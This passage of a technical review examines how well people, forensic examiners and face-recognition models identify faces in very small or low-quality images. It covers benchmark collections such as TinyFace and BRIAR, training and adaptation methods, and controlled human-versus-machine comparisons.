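Outer features, such as hair and face outline, are less dependable outside the laboratory. Celebrities often keep a distinctive haircut in all their publicity pictures. In the Glasgow pairs, the two photographs of each person were taken only minutes apart, so the hair was the same in both, and Bindemann and colleagues left it visible. A robbery suspect may have had a haircut since the crime, and many innocent people will have the same hairline as the robber. Viewers who rely on hair and outline could therefore do worse than the scores in these tests suggest.

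Clothes and gait contributed little to recognition in Burton and colleagues' videos. Covering a lecturer's body with a black rectangle, or replacing the moving clip with seven stills, lowered recognition slightly, while covering the head lowered it drastically. Burton and colleagues concluded that the students were recognising faces, but covering the head also hid the hair and the outline of the head, so the experiment does not show which part of the head the students used.

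### Examiners and super-recognisers

Burton and colleagues also tested 20 police officers, with an average of 13.5 years of service, on the Glasgow security camera footage. The officers did no better than the students who had never met the lecturers.

Forensic face examiners are more accurate when the image is better. Merino and colleagues summarise a test by Norell and colleagues in which 17 forensic experts and 50 students compared 30 pairs of images, each a studio photograph and a surveillance image. Participants rated each pair from −4 (certainly different people) to +4 (certainly the same). The experts' accuracy was 94–99% for surveillance images of 286 × 386 pixels and 45–54% for those of 50 × 68. Those dimensions are for the whole image, so the faces were smaller by an unknown amount.

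The experts were less confident with poorer images, giving answers closer to the middle of the scale, especially for mated pairs. This is useful because an examiner who declines to give an opinion does not implicate anybody. The students were also least accurate on the worst images, but on mated pairs they did better with the middle quality than with the best.

Super-recognisers are people with an unusual natural ability to recognise faces. *Face Recognition in Low Quality Images* describes a study of four who worked in a police force. They scored well above normal on several tests, with one result of 93% on 60 trials using 30 × 45 pixel images of 30 celebrities. However, these faces were familiar, and the images had more detail than Bindemann and colleagues' 20-pixel ones. The result does not show how well super-recognisers would do with a stranger in a tiny image, which is the more common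 problem in police work.

### Making a poor image easier to see

A pixelated face becomes easier to recognise when the viewer squints or steps back, even though both blur it further. Harmon attributed this to the edges of the squares, which add fine patterns that were not in the photograph. These patterns interfere with the coarse ones that remain from the face.

Harmon and Julesz tested which of the patterns added by the blocks make a face hard to recognise. Their block portrait of Abraham Lincoln kept detail from the photograph up to 10 cycles per picture height, and everything finer came from the blocks. Removing all the patterns above 10 cycles made Lincoln much easier to see. Removing only those above 40 took away the sharp edges but helped just a little, while removing only those between 10 and 40 helped more. Added patterns seem to interfere most when they are close in scale to the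 remaining detail of the face.

Block patterns are also strongest near that scale, which might have produced the same result. Harmon and Julesz therefore added random noise of constant strength to a smoothly blurred Lincoln. Noise just finer than the remaining detail hid the face more than noise at least four times finer. Later work complicated this explanation by showing that adding fine noise to a pixelated picture can also make the face easier to recognise, even though the block patterns remain at full strength. The noise may stop viewers from seeing the picture as an arrangement of squares.

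Shrinking a pixelated face on the screen has much the same effect as stepping back from it. Bindemann and colleagues displayed their 20-pixel faces at 350 screen pixels wide and then reduced both pictures in each pair. At a quarter of the original size, accuracy rose by 13% on mated pairs and 12% on non-mated ones. Reducing the pictures to an eighth brought no further gain. In a later experiment, overall accuracy rose less, from 64.4% to 70.0%. Viewers accepted mated pairs most accurately when the small pixelated face was next to a large sharp one, and rejected non-mated pairs most accurately when both were small. Examiners don't know in advance which kind of pair they are looking at, so they should try both arrangements.

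Reducing the quality of a good photograph to match a poor one seems to help recognition little. Liu, Burton and colleagues (2003), in *Face Recognition Is Robust With Incongruent Image Resolution*, tried this with security video and found that it made little difference to recognition memory.

Another approach is to exaggerate the face. Researchers at the Australian National University place more than 120 markers on a photograph and use software to enlarge every difference from an average face, so that a slightly narrow face becomes narrower. They found that this improved recognition of strangers' blurred faces. On a real surveillance image, somebody would first have to place the markers on barely visible features, and the software would exaggerate any error in their placement. The researchers also proposed alternating a coarse view of the whole face with sharp close-ups of its parts, for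 cases such as drone video where the connection cannot carry the whole face in detail.

Contrast enhancement can make a face harder to recognise. According to the ANU team, strengthening fine detail helps with a smoothly blurred face, but in a pixelated one it mostly strengthens the edges of the squares.

Showing a moving clip instead of a still helps people recognise a face they know. *Memory for moving faces* (Roark, Barrett and colleagues, 2003), a review of the research, found the benefit much less certain for unfamiliar faces.

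*Face Recognition in Low Quality Images* reports that averaging several viewers' answers improved accuracy on small pictures of celebrities. Merino and colleagues cite similar gains for face comparison generally, but found no evidence that police forces combine judgements in this way.

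## How do recognition models handle very small faces?

Recognition models also lose the features they depend on most when a face becomes very small. *FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026) compared which parts of a face a network responds to at different resolutions. The network relied on skin texture and detail around the eyes, nose and mouth in sharp images, and on the broad shape of the face in degraded ones. A network trained only on sharp photographs may learn little about broad shape. When a tiny face is enlarged, it also becomes a smooth image unlike any in that network's training data.

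### Why unreadable faces resemble one another

In 2021, Deng and colleagues reported that the embeddings of unreadable faces cluster in one region, whoever the faces belong to, instead of lying near the embeddings of clear photographs of the same people. Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, looked for this effect in TinyFace, a collection of very small faces. They ran a face detector on pictures of pedestrians, which gave them mostly unreadable faces. They then averaged the embeddings of those faces to find the centre of the region. A significant share of the TinyFace images had embeddings very close to that centre.

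Crowding near the unreadable region makes strangers' embeddings similar. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, and the first measured how far it leans towards that region. Two strangers might have the embeddings (0.90, 0.44, 0) and (0.90, 0, 0.44). They share only the first number, yet their cosine similarity is 0.81, far above the threshold of 0.356 that Merino and colleagues used.

Deng and colleagues proposed subtracting the shared part. If u is the direction of the unreadable region, each embedding v becomes

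v′ = v − (v · u)u.

The two strangers now have (0, 0.44, 0) and (0, 0, 0.44), with a similarity of 0. Subtracting the shared part keeps it from dominating the comparison but adds no information about identity, so if what remains is mostly noise, the comparison will be noisy too.

Chai and colleagues built the correction into training. They scored each face by multiplying its distance from the unreadable region by the ratio of its distance from the nearest wrong person to its distance from the right one. Training then pushed low-scoring faces away from the region. On TinyFace, rank-1 accuracy was 73.1%, only slightly above the 71.4% of a strong existing method that they retrained themselves. The gain was larger on SurvFace, a set of faces from real security cameras, where the model accepted 48% of mated pairs instead of 40% at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. This would be expected if crowding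 causes errors by giving pairs of strangers high similarity scores, because a strict threshold has to be set above nearly all of those scores.

The kind of error probably depends on the resolution of the gallery images. If the probe and the gallery images are both tiny, both may fall into the crowded region and produce false matches. If the gallery is sharp, its embeddings lie elsewhere, and a tiny probe will tend to match no one, including the right person. A test by Luevano and colleagues, which fixed the threshold and shrank the probes, fits the second case. For a model trained on sharp faces, the false match rate was lower at 28 pixels than at full size in all four demographic groups. At 14 pixels and below, every model rejected more than 90% of pairs showing the same person.

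### What the test collections contain

Most work on small faces uses a few public collections. One is TinyFace, which Cheng, Zhu and Gong built from social media photographs and described in *Low-Resolution Face Recognition* (2018). They kept faces that an automatic detector measured at 32 × 32 pixels or smaller, and spent about 280 hours removing false detections. The faces are 6 to 32 pixels tall. The average face is 20 pixels tall and 16 wide, with the eyes about 7 pixels apart.

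| Collection | Probes | Gallery |
|---|---|---|
| TinyFace | 3,728 very small faces | 157,871 equally small faces, of which 4,443 show the people in the probes |
| SCface | Security-camera images from 4.2, 2.6 and 1.0 metres | Sharp photographs |
| IJB-S | Surveillance video; 398 videos of 202 people in all | Other surveillance video, or sharp photographs |
| BRIAR (Protocol 3.1) | 5,435 long-range video clips of 260 people | 86,958 controlled images of 615 people |

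The usual score on TinyFace is rank-1 accuracy in a closed-set test. Guessing would almost never succeed, because each person has fewer than two images on average among nearly 158,000. But Cheng and colleagues split each person's images between probe and gallery at random, so a probe and its match may come from the same occasion, with the same hair and lighting.

SCface is easier than TinyFace despite its resolution gap. Chai and colleagues reached 97.1% rank-1 at 4.2 metres, the distance with the smallest faces, and 99.8% at 1 metre. It probably helps that SCface has sharp reference photographs and lacks TinyFace's 153,428 distractors, which are gallery images of unknown people.

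In IJB-S and BRIAR, the size and quality of a face change within a single clip. Air turbulence also distorts faces in BRIAR's long-range footage in ways that shrinking a photograph does not.

### Teaching a network with small images

Labelled images of small faces are scarce. TinyFace provides 7,804 training images, while WebFace4M, a commonly used set of web photographs, has about 4 million images of some 206,000 people. The easiest remedy is therefore to shrink the web photographs. Luevano and colleagues reduced each one to a smaller size, such as 56 pixels, enlarged it back to 112, and trained the network to identify the same person. Because the resulting images lack fine texture, the network learns to rely on features that still distinguish people.

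Distillation gives the network more guidance. A "teacher" network, already trained on sharp faces, receives the sharp photograph, while a "student" receives the shrunken copy. Besides learning to name the person, the student learns to copy the teacher's embedding. In the version that Luevano and colleagues used, the training penalty includes

λ × ‖student embedding − teacher embedding‖²,

where λ sets the weight of this term, plus a similar term for the stored numbers that represent each person. The student thereby learns where a sharp photograph of this face would land. It cannot recover what the shrinking removed, but it can learn which coarse shapes tend to go with which sharp faces.

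A third approach changes the margin, which most modern training methods use to separate different people's embeddings. During training, the network compares each embedding with a stored centre for every person in the collection. CosFace, a popular method, subtracts a margin from the similarity to the right person's centre before comparing it with the other similarities. With a margin of 0.4, a similarity of 0.5 counts as only 0.1, so training keeps pulling the embedding towards the right centre until it is clearly closer to that centre than to any other. This may do harm when a face is unreadable, because the network can then bring the embedding closer only by memorising something irrelevant, such as the background.

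AdaFace varies the margin with image quality so that it emphasises difficult images only when their quality is good enough to learn from. It estimates quality from the length of the embedding before scaling, since poor images tend to produce shorter embeddings. In *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints*, Dilaver and Riggan (2026) found that this length had a correlation of only 0.10 with an established quality measure on 1,000 web photographs. An alternative based on how close an embedding lies to other people's centres reached about 0.5.

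AdaFace's benefit on small faces is modest. Narayan and Patel list networks trained on the same web photographs with either AdaFace or ArcFace, which uses one fixed margin. The AdaFace networks scored 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points higher on TinyFace. When Dilaver and Riggan trained from scratch on a smaller collection, the two methods tied at about 60%, and their own margin reached only 55%.

### Adapting a large model without damaging it

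Another option is to fine-tune a model that already works on sharp faces, which means continuing its training on the few real low-resolution images available. A large network can easily lose what it had learned, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Narayan and Patel report that fine-tuning on TinyFace's training images lowered rank-1 accuracy on its test images from 72.7% to 71.3% for a CosFace model and from 73.3% to 71.1% for an ArcFace one. On BRIAR, at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, CosFace models accepted between 23% and 34% of mated pairs before fine-tuning, and one accepted 12% afterwards. Dilaver and Riggan's model improved slightly on TinyFace, from 74.8% to 75.1%, but became less accurate on sharp photographs.

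One way to limit the damage is to freeze the network and train small additions to it. Narayan, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *PETAL face*, used low-rank modules. A layer of a network multiplies its input by a large grid of numbers. A low-rank module adds a correction made from two thin grids. For a layer of 512 × 512 numbers, or 262,144, a module of rank 8 needs only 2 × 512 × 8 = 8,192. PETALface attaches two such modules to each adapted layer, one meant for sharp images and the other for poor ones, and computes

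output = W₀x + αW₁x + (1 − α)W₂x.

Here x is the input, W₀ the frozen layer, and W₁ and W₂ the modules. A separate network scores the quality q of each image, and α = 0.5 + (q − t), where t is a threshold calculated from the collection. With t = 0.6 and q = 0.3, α is 0.2, so the module for poor images has four times the weight of the other. A sharp gallery photograph and a blurry probe therefore go through slightly different networks but end up in the same embedding space, which two separate networks would not guarantee. PETALface trains only 0.48% of the parameters and scored 75.5% on TinyFace.

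Dilaver and Riggan's adapter lets the patches of a face exchange information, so clearer regions can influence the correction of more degraded ones. It adds about 200,000 trainable parameters to a frozen network of 116 million and raised rank-1 accuracy on TinyFace from 74.8% to 76.0%. For collections of mixed image quality, Dilaver and Riggan weaken the correction as quality rises, so the network processes sharp faces almost as it would without the adapter.

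FaceMoE, a mixture of experts, changes the network's structure. Like many current networks, it divides the face into patches, but it replaces one standard processing block in each layer with three parallel blocks, the experts. A small router sends each patch to two of them. Without being assigned roles, one expert came to handle mainly edges, hair and background, another smooth areas such as cheeks and forehead, and another the eyes and nose. Fine-tuning then changed some experts more than others, which preserved part of what the network had already learned. The design adds capacity but requires 1.66 times the computation. On TinyFace it scored 76.2%, compared with 75.1% for the same network without experts.

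### Combining video frames

A video gives a recogniser many frames of a face, but most may be useless. The simplest method averages the embeddings of all frames into one, called a template. According to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), a survey, plain averaging dilutes identity cues because poor or redundant frames count as much as good ones. Crowding makes this worse, because the embeddings of unreadable frames lie close together. If eight of ten frames are unreadable, they pull the template towards the region they share with everyone else's unreadable frames.

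Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *TransFIRA+*, trained a copy of the recogniser to predict, from a single frame, how similar its embedding will be to the average for the right person, and by how much it will beat the closest wrong person. The system discards any frame whose predicted lead is zero or less and weights the rest by predicted similarity:

template = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

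where z is a frame's embedding and w its weight. If no frame survives, there is no template and the system returns no answer.

On BRIAR, at a false match rate of one in a million, choosing frames this way raised the share of mated pairs accepted from 8.5% with plain averaging to 59.8%. That recogniser was trained only on web photographs. One trained on BRIAR's own footage reached 75% with plain averaging, so choosing frames well made up for part of the difference in training. Tu and colleagues also found that a frame's apparent sharpness is a poor guide to its usefulness, since some blurred faces remained distinctive to the model and some clear ones did not.

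### Changing the pictures instead of the model

Without retraining the model, the operator can also reduce the mismatch between a sharp gallery and a poor probe, either by enlarging the probe with super-resolution software, which fills in plausible detail, or by degrading the gallery until it resembles the probe.

Super-resolution has a bad record on real small faces. Cheng and colleagues combined three super-resolution programs with two recognisers, which they fine-tuned on the enlarged pictures. All six combinations did worse than the same recogniser without super-resolution. The better recogniser fell from 32.1% to between 26.0% and 29.4%, probably because artefacts in the enlarged faces interfered with recognition. Cheng and colleagues reached 44.8% by training a super-resolution program and a recogniser together, partly on real small faces, so that the program had to produce detail useful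 for identifying people.

Degrading the gallery throws away good detail, but it makes the comparison fairer because both embeddings then come from similar pictures. Training or enrolling on deliberately obscured faces follows the same logic. *Degrade or Super-Resolve to Recognize?* (Grm, Özata and colleagues, 2025) compared degradation with super-resolution on SCface and on DroneSURF, a set of drone footage. Combining the two worked best for relatively good probes, but degrading the gallery alone worked better for poor ones.

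### How high are the scores?

| System | Rank-1 on TinyFace |
|---|---|
| Best standard recogniser tested by Cheng and colleagues, 2018 | 32.1% |
| Joint enlarger and recogniser, Cheng and colleagues, 2018 | 44.8% |
| Chai and colleagues, 2023 | 73.1% |
| PETALface, 2024 | 75.5% |
| Dilaver and Riggan, 2026 | 76.0% |
| FaceMoE, 2026 | 76.2% |
| FaceLiVTv2, four small models for phones, 2026 | 46.1% to 49.6% |
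| EdgeFace-S, a small model trained at 56 pixels by Luevano and colleagues, 2026 | 61.4% |

Scores more than doubled between 2018 and 2023 and have since risen by about three points. Even the best system ranks the wrong person first for almost one probe in four. The ranking at the top means little, because the gap between FaceMoE and the model by Dilaver and Riggan is seven probes out of 3,728.

Setyawan, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed the models in *FaceLiVTv2* to run in under a millisecond on an iPhone 15 Pro. The largest scores 99.8% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test with faces averaging 119 pixels in height, but 49.5% on TinyFace. The model's small size alone does not explain the low score. EdgeFace-S has 3.65 million parameters, fewer than three of the four FaceLiVTv2 models, and it reached 59.7% on TinyFace with no small faces in its training data. Luevano and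 colleagues warn that TinyFace scores from different papers can differ by tens of points just because the faces were aligned differently. Setyawan and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on TinyFace's few training images, which may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

BRIAR scores are even harder to compare. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, FaceMoE accepted 42% of mated pairs, while Tu and colleagues' baseline model accepted 84%. The baseline's scores are all multiples of 1/260, which suggests that Tu and colleagues merged all the clips of each of the 260 people into one template. Matching those templates would be much easier than matching single clips.

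FaceMoE's rank-1 accuracy on IJB-S was 44.8% when both probe and gallery were surveillance video. In an open-set version of the test, with the threshold set so that only 1% of searches for people who weren't in the gallery returned a match, it found 14.9% of the people who were.

### Shrunken photographs and native small images

In a 2026 study, Luevano and colleagues at Idiap, a Swiss research institute, tested whether models that do well on shrunken photographs also do well on faces that were small when the camera captured them. They trained EdgeFace-S from scratch on WebFace4M at several sizes, using different interpolation methods for shrinking and enlarging. Only 4 of the 12 combinations trained stably. They tested every model on TinyFace and on three collections of clear photographs shrunk to between 56 and 7 pixels.

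For TinyFace, the table gives mean average precision, which is higher when a model ranks all images of the right person near the top. Luevano and colleagues used two alignment programs, and the table shows results for both.

| Training images | Shrunken photographs, verification accuracy | TinyFace, learned aligner | TinyFace, padded crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp only | 78.9% | 52.6% | 47.2% |
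| Shrunk to 56 pixels | 80.3% | 54.7% | 49.3% |
| Shrunk to 28 pixels | 80.7% | 49.3% | 48.5% |
| Shrunk to 14 pixels | 79.7% | not given | 45.7% |

The model trained at 28 pixels did best on the shrunken photographs, half a point ahead of the one trained at 56 pixels. On TinyFace with the learned aligner, it came last, 5.4 points behind the 56-pixel model and also behind the model trained only on sharp faces. With padded crops, it still beat the model trained on sharp faces, so the change in ranking depends partly on the aligner. The 56-pixel model had the best average precision on TinyFace with both the learned aligner and padded crops.

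The other methods lost their lead on TinyFace more consistently. Distillation at 28 pixels gave the best result on shrunken photographs, 82.2%, but trailed plain retraining on TinyFace. Luevano and colleagues also tried a small translator network that adjusts the probe and leaves the recogniser frozen. It beat the sharp-only model on shrunken photographs but did worse than that model on TinyFace at every training size, apparently because it had learned mainly to smooth the picture.

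Training on more realistic degradation helped less than one might expect. One model trained on images degraded by random blur, resizing, noise and JPEG compression, most of them applied twice. It tied with the 56-pixel model at rank-1 on TinyFace, but its accuracy on sharp LFW photographs dropped from 99.5% to 93.5%. Super-resolution again lowered accuracy, even though its training rewarded it for preserving identity. A larger EdgeFace model scored 71.1% at rank-1 when given the aligned small face directly, 52.2% when super-resolution was applied first, and 64.0% after further joint training with the translator.

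Luevano and colleagues offer two reasons for the gap. Interpolation does not reproduce the blur, noise and compression of a real camera, so a model can adapt to the wrong kind of degradation. Alignment software also locates eyes and mouths much less reliably in native small images. The researchers think degradation is the main cause because the models they compared used the same aligner. The padded-crop results weaken that argument a little, because changing the aligner changed which training size performed worst.

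An earlier comparison by Cheng and colleagues points the same way. They shrank 169,403 clear photographs to 20 × 16 pixels and arranged them the same way as TinyFace. Their better recogniser put the right person among the top 20 for 63.4% of the shrunken probes, but only 44.5% of TinyFace's natively small ones. The two sets contained different people and photographs, and TinyFace includes faces smaller than 20 × 16, so not all of the gap comes from how the images became small.

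Training on shrunken faces did not make error rates fairer across racial groups. Luevano and colleagues set one threshold for all groups and tested on sharp photographs. The model trained only on sharp faces wrongly accepted 0.74% of pairs showing two different African subjects, and 0.07% of such pairs for Caucasian subjects. After training at 56 pixels, the rates were 1.10% and 0.03%. The Caucasian figures come from only one or two false matches among 3,000 pairs, but that group had the lowest rate in every test.

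A score from tests that use only shrunken images is therefore likely to be too optimistic for a distant camera, and it may also favour the wrong method. It is more relevant to a clear photograph that somebody has deliberately shrunk before publishing, because that image really was degraded by software. Even then, the order of the steps matters, because researchers commonly align the clear face before shrinking it, which gives the model correctly placed eyes. Anyone who has only the published picture must find the eyes in the small image.

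## Who does better on the same image, people or machines?

On shrunken police portraits, an ordinary recognition model beat untrained people by a wide margin until the eyes were only 5 pixels apart, at which point both failed. That result comes from the *Peepers & Pixels* experiment, in which Merino and colleagues gave the same 320 pairs of portraits to 100 people and to a model trained with ArcFace. Several earlier works said that people do better on poor images, but most of them used other kinds of damage or older networks, or did not test people.

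### The same 320 pairs

The portraits came from MORPH, a research collection of police photographs. Merino and colleagues used only men, African American and Caucasian, and compared each man only with others from his own group. They discarded unusually bright or dark pictures and manually removed any with odd colours, turned heads or covered faces. One portrait in each pair kept its original 400 × 480 pixels. They shrank the other until its IPD was 30, 20, 15, 10 or 5 pixels, then enlarged it back to the original size. At an IPD of 10, the portrait had only about 40 × 48 distinct pixels.

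Each image size had 64 pairs, half of them showing the same person. The viewers were university students and staff with no training in comparing faces. They had 15 seconds per pair and could answer No, Probably Not, Unsure, Probably Yes or Yes. The researchers included 16 pairs, each two copies of the same sharp image, to catch anyone who had stopped paying attention. They also ran ArcFace on the 320 test pairs with its threshold at 0.356.

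| IPD in pixels | People correct | ArcFace correct | ArcFace's lead | People's certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 96.9% | 30.7 points | 79.3% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 98.4% | 34.9 points | 78.5% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 100% | 41.7 points | 78.0% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 95.3% | 44.6 points | 77.0% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 26.6% | −9.3 points | 70.7% |

ArcFace's lead was widest at an IPD of 10 pixels, where it judged 61 of the 64 pairs correctly. The lead grew because people got worse, while ArcFace's score changed by no more than three pairs between 30 and 10 pixels. Each size had its own set of pairs, so some sets may have been easier than others.

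Certainty is the average score of viewers' answers, where a plain Yes or No counts as 1, a "Probably" as 0.5 and Unsure as 0. Between the largest and smallest faces, accuracy fell by 30 points and certainty by less than 9. Viewers' confidence was therefore a poor indicator that a picture had become useless.

| IPD in pixels | People, mated pairs | People, non-mated pairs | ArcFace, mated pairs | ArcFace, non-mated pairs |
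|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.1% | 68.2% | 100% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 63.3% | 63.5% | 100% | 96.9% |
| 15 | 54.3% | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 44.0% | 57.4% | 96.9% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 29.0% | 42.7% | 18.8% | 34.4% |

People lost more accuracy on pairs showing the same person than on pairs showing different people. Merino and colleagues suggest that viewers of the smallest faces fell back on hair, ears and outline, where a visible difference can rule out a match. A bias toward answering "different" could have the same effect, because a blurred portrait and a sharp one look different even when they show the same person.

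### Did people do worse than chance?

Merino and colleagues describe people as at chance at 10 pixels and below chance at 5, but their scoring complicates both descriptions. They never counted an Unsure answer as correct, so someone who pressed the five buttons at random would be right 40% of the time, not 50%. They also recorded time-outs as Unsure.

The certainty figures limit how many answers could have been Unsure. At 10 pixels, certainty was 77%, so at most 23% of answers were Unsure, and only if all the others were a plain Yes or No. In that case, viewers were right on 50.7/77, or 66%, of the pairs they gave an opinion on. If nobody chose Unsure, they were right on 50.7%, which is about chance. Viewers may therefore have been getting some useful information from the picture at this size.

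At 5 pixels, the same calculation gives at most 35.9/70.7, or 51%. Viewers accepted 29% of the mated pairs and at least 29% of the non-mated pairs, so they could not tell the two kinds of pair apart.

### Why did ArcFace fail at 5 pixels?

At an IPD of 5, ArcFace accepted 6 of the 32 mated pairs and 21 of the 32 non-mated ones. It got 17 of the 64 pairs right (27%), while the average person got about 23 (35.9%). With so few pairs, a 95% confidence interval for ArcFace's score runs from about 17% to 38%, which includes the people's score. A program that rejected every pair would have scored 50%, higher than both. The people's higher score is therefore weak evidence that they have any skill at this size that machines lack.

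ArcFace accepted non-mated pairs more often than mated ones. If the tiny pictures had simply carried no information, it should have accepted both about equally often. The most likely cause is how the researchers chose the pairs. To imitate the look-alikes that a police search returns, they scored the portraits with ArcFace and kept mated pairs with low scores and non-mated pairs with high ones. The chosen strangers probably resembled each other in broad features, such as head shape and complexion, more than the two photographs of one man did. In larger images, finer detail could correct this, but at 5 pixels only the broad likeness remained, so the strangers looked like the better match.

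*Recognizing Tiny Faces* (Mynepalli, 2019), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a similar tendency in a model tuned to faces 16 pixels high. The model gave high scores to pairs of different people of the same race, apparently because it relied on race and face shape. These cues help little when both men in every pair belong to the same racial group.

The fixed threshold also contributed. A higher one would have prevented some of the false matches, but ArcFace would then have rejected the few mated pairs it still accepted. When Luevano and colleagues shrank their probes, false matches generally became rarer, so the large number here may be peculiar to these pairs or this model. Merino and colleagues did not test a model adapted to small faces, so the 5 pixels at which one ordinary model failed may not be the limit for machines.

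### How much of the gap comes from low resolution?

Networks already beat people on sharp photographs, so low resolution cannot explain all of ArcFace's lead. Merino and colleagues did not test pairs in which both portraits were sharp, but their viewers' 66.2% at 30 pixels is about what untrained people score on the Kent test, which uses good photographs of strangers. Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, found that six commercial recognition networks outperformed typical people on standard face-matching tests, and the best were almost perfect. Much of the 31-point gap at 30 pixels would therefore probably exist with sharp photographs too. ArcFace's lead grew by another 14 points at 10 pixels, which is a better estimate of the effect of low resolution itself.

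Choosing pairs by ArcFace's own scores made the test harder for ArcFace than for the viewers. It probably made it harder for the viewers too, since Hancock and colleagues found that the same pairs tend to be difficult for both people and networks. But ArcFace had almost no trouble down to 10 pixels, even with the same-person pairs that were hardest for it among these portraits.

People also saw the whole portrait, including hair, ears and neck, while a model of this kind normally works from an aligned crop that leaves most of these out.

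Other choices favoured the machine. The viewers had never seen these men before. In another experiment, people watching television clips could name about half of the celebrities at an IPD below 5. A detective who knows a suspect well might therefore recognise him in a picture where ArcFace fails. This is a guess, because the experiments used different pictures and tasks.

Professional examiners might also have done better than students, though probably not by 45 points. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites a test by White and colleagues in which professionals compared a face with the eight most similar passport photographs that software found among more than a million. The examiners reached roughly 70% correct detection.

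The method of shrinking the images also made the test easier for ArcFace, because software reduced well-lit frontal portraits without adding camera noise or compression. Models score worse on faces that were small when the camera captured them, so ArcFace would probably score below 95% on street-camera images at an IPD of 10.

### Earlier claims that people do better

Researchers long treated human ability as the standard to reach. In *Face Recognition by Humans*, Sinha, Balas and colleagues described the aim of computer vision as building systems that equal and eventually surpass people. Phillips and O'Toole report in *Comparison of Human and Computer Performance Across Face Recognition Experiments* that face recognition competitions have included systematic comparisons with people since 2005.

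Machines did better than people in some early comparisons. For *Comparing Face Recognition Algorithms to Humans on Challenging Tasks* (2012), Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues used pairs of frontal photographs that differed in lighting and appearance. They sorted the pairs by how difficult they were for an algorithm. Algorithms were more accurate than people on the good (easiest) and moderate pairs and about equal on the poor (hardest) ones. In *The Accuracy of Machines in Facial Recognition*, an article from AFCEA, a US military communications association, O'Toole recalls experiments at her university in which machines did better on easy and moderate pairs but people did better on the hardest. The 2012 pairs were hard because of awkward lighting and changed appearance, so the results don't show much about how many pixels people or machines need.

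Later writers applied the idea to small or blurred pictures. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) tested it and found that people beat neural networks at classifying images with added blur or noise. But the task was general image classification, not face matching, and recognising a blurred dog takes much less detail than telling two similar men apart.

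*Assessing the usefulness of super-resolution algorithms for cross-resolution face recognition* (2018) states that networks perform poorly compared to humans on low-resolution faces, but it tested four networks and no people. One network still judged more than 80% of pairs correctly when the probe image was shrunk to 24 × 24 pixels, where guessing would give 50%.

Mynepalli illustrates the same claim with a pair of photographs that scores 0.65 at high resolution and 0.39 at very low resolution, and writes that people can still match the faces by hairstyle and face shape. The experiments again test machines. With the false match rate set at 1 in 1,000, a standard model accepted 90% of pairs showing the same person when the faces were over 60 pixels high, but only 16% when they were 17 to 23 pixels high. Adapting the model to small faces nearly doubled its success at the smallest sizes, so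 part of that weakness came from its training.

*A Study on the Impact of Face Image Quality on Face Recognition* (2023) gives more direct evidence that people do better. It sorted photographs by high, middle and low quality, tested people and networks on pairs of images from different groups, and concluded that people were better at matching two images of very different quality. It also describes an older comparison on YouTube videos, in which people beat machines, especially when they could see more than the face. Quality in these tests includes lighting, pose and focus as well as size, so the results do not directly contradict those on shrunken portraits. Cropping the pictures more tightly made people less accurate, which suggests that some of their advantage came from the surroundings.

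The survey *Face Recognition in Low Quality Images* describes human recognition as very robust to changes in lighting and pose but very poor with low resolution and blur, which is the opposite of the view in the psychological literature.

### Vision-language models

Models that take both images and text, such as GPT-4o, can also compare faces, and they may use hair and clothing as people do. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) varied how tightly the photographs in a standard test were cropped. General-purpose models did better with more of the surroundings in view, though too much background made some of them less accurate. Dedicated face networks were very accurate on tight crops and clearly beat the general-purpose models on several harder datasets, including the surveillance set IJB-S.

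*FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested people, dedicated networks and 28 vision-language models on the same multiple-choice questions. The low-resolution questions used faces from TinyFace, which were small when captured. A typical question shows five tiny faces and asks which of the last four belong to the person in the first. PETALface, a network adapted to small faces, answered 74% correctly, GPT-4o 49% and the best open model 44%. Random choice scored 27%. GPT-4o's score may understate its ability, because the benchmark counts a refusal as a wrong answer. In one published example, GPT-4o said it couldn't determine whether the same person appeared in several images.

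On the 500 questions in the benchmark's face-recognition category that ask for faces to be compared, five graduate students scored 85%, a large open model, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 69%, and the dedicated networks scored 93%. Four-fifths of these questions use larger, clearer photographs, so this ranking mostly applies to good images. The category's other 300 questions ask for a celebrity's name, and the students knew only a third of them. This lowered their average for the whole category to 65.5%, behind Gemini 1.5 Pro at 70.0% and Qwen2-VL-72B at 69.1%. In *FaceLLM*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) trained a model further on descriptions of faces, which raised its score in this category only from 66.0% to 66.1%.

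A vision-language model's answers can also be too coarse for recognition at a strict threshold. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), one model produced only two distinct similarity scores, and only four models gave scores fine enough to set a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. On a collection with few images per person, some of the stronger models had an equal error rate of about 35%, compared with 50% for guessing. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and newer models may do considerably better.

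### What would a fair comparison need?

A fair test would give people and machines the same pixels. *Twin identification over viewpoint change* (2022), in which a network outperformed people at telling identical twins apart, cropped every picture to the inner face. With small faces, this would remove the hair and outline that people rely on most. A more informative test would use both tight crops and whole portraits, and include a model that can use the whole portrait. Comparing the results would show how much of each side's score came from the inner face.

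The choice of pairs shouldn't depend on the model under test. Researchers could select hard pairs with a different model and add a random sample of ordinary ones. Each pair should also appear at every size, with different viewers seeing different versions, so that changes in accuracy reflect resolution rather than differences between the pairs. More pairs would also help, since measuring accuracy to within two points takes roughly 450 pairs at each size for a system that is right about 95% of the time.

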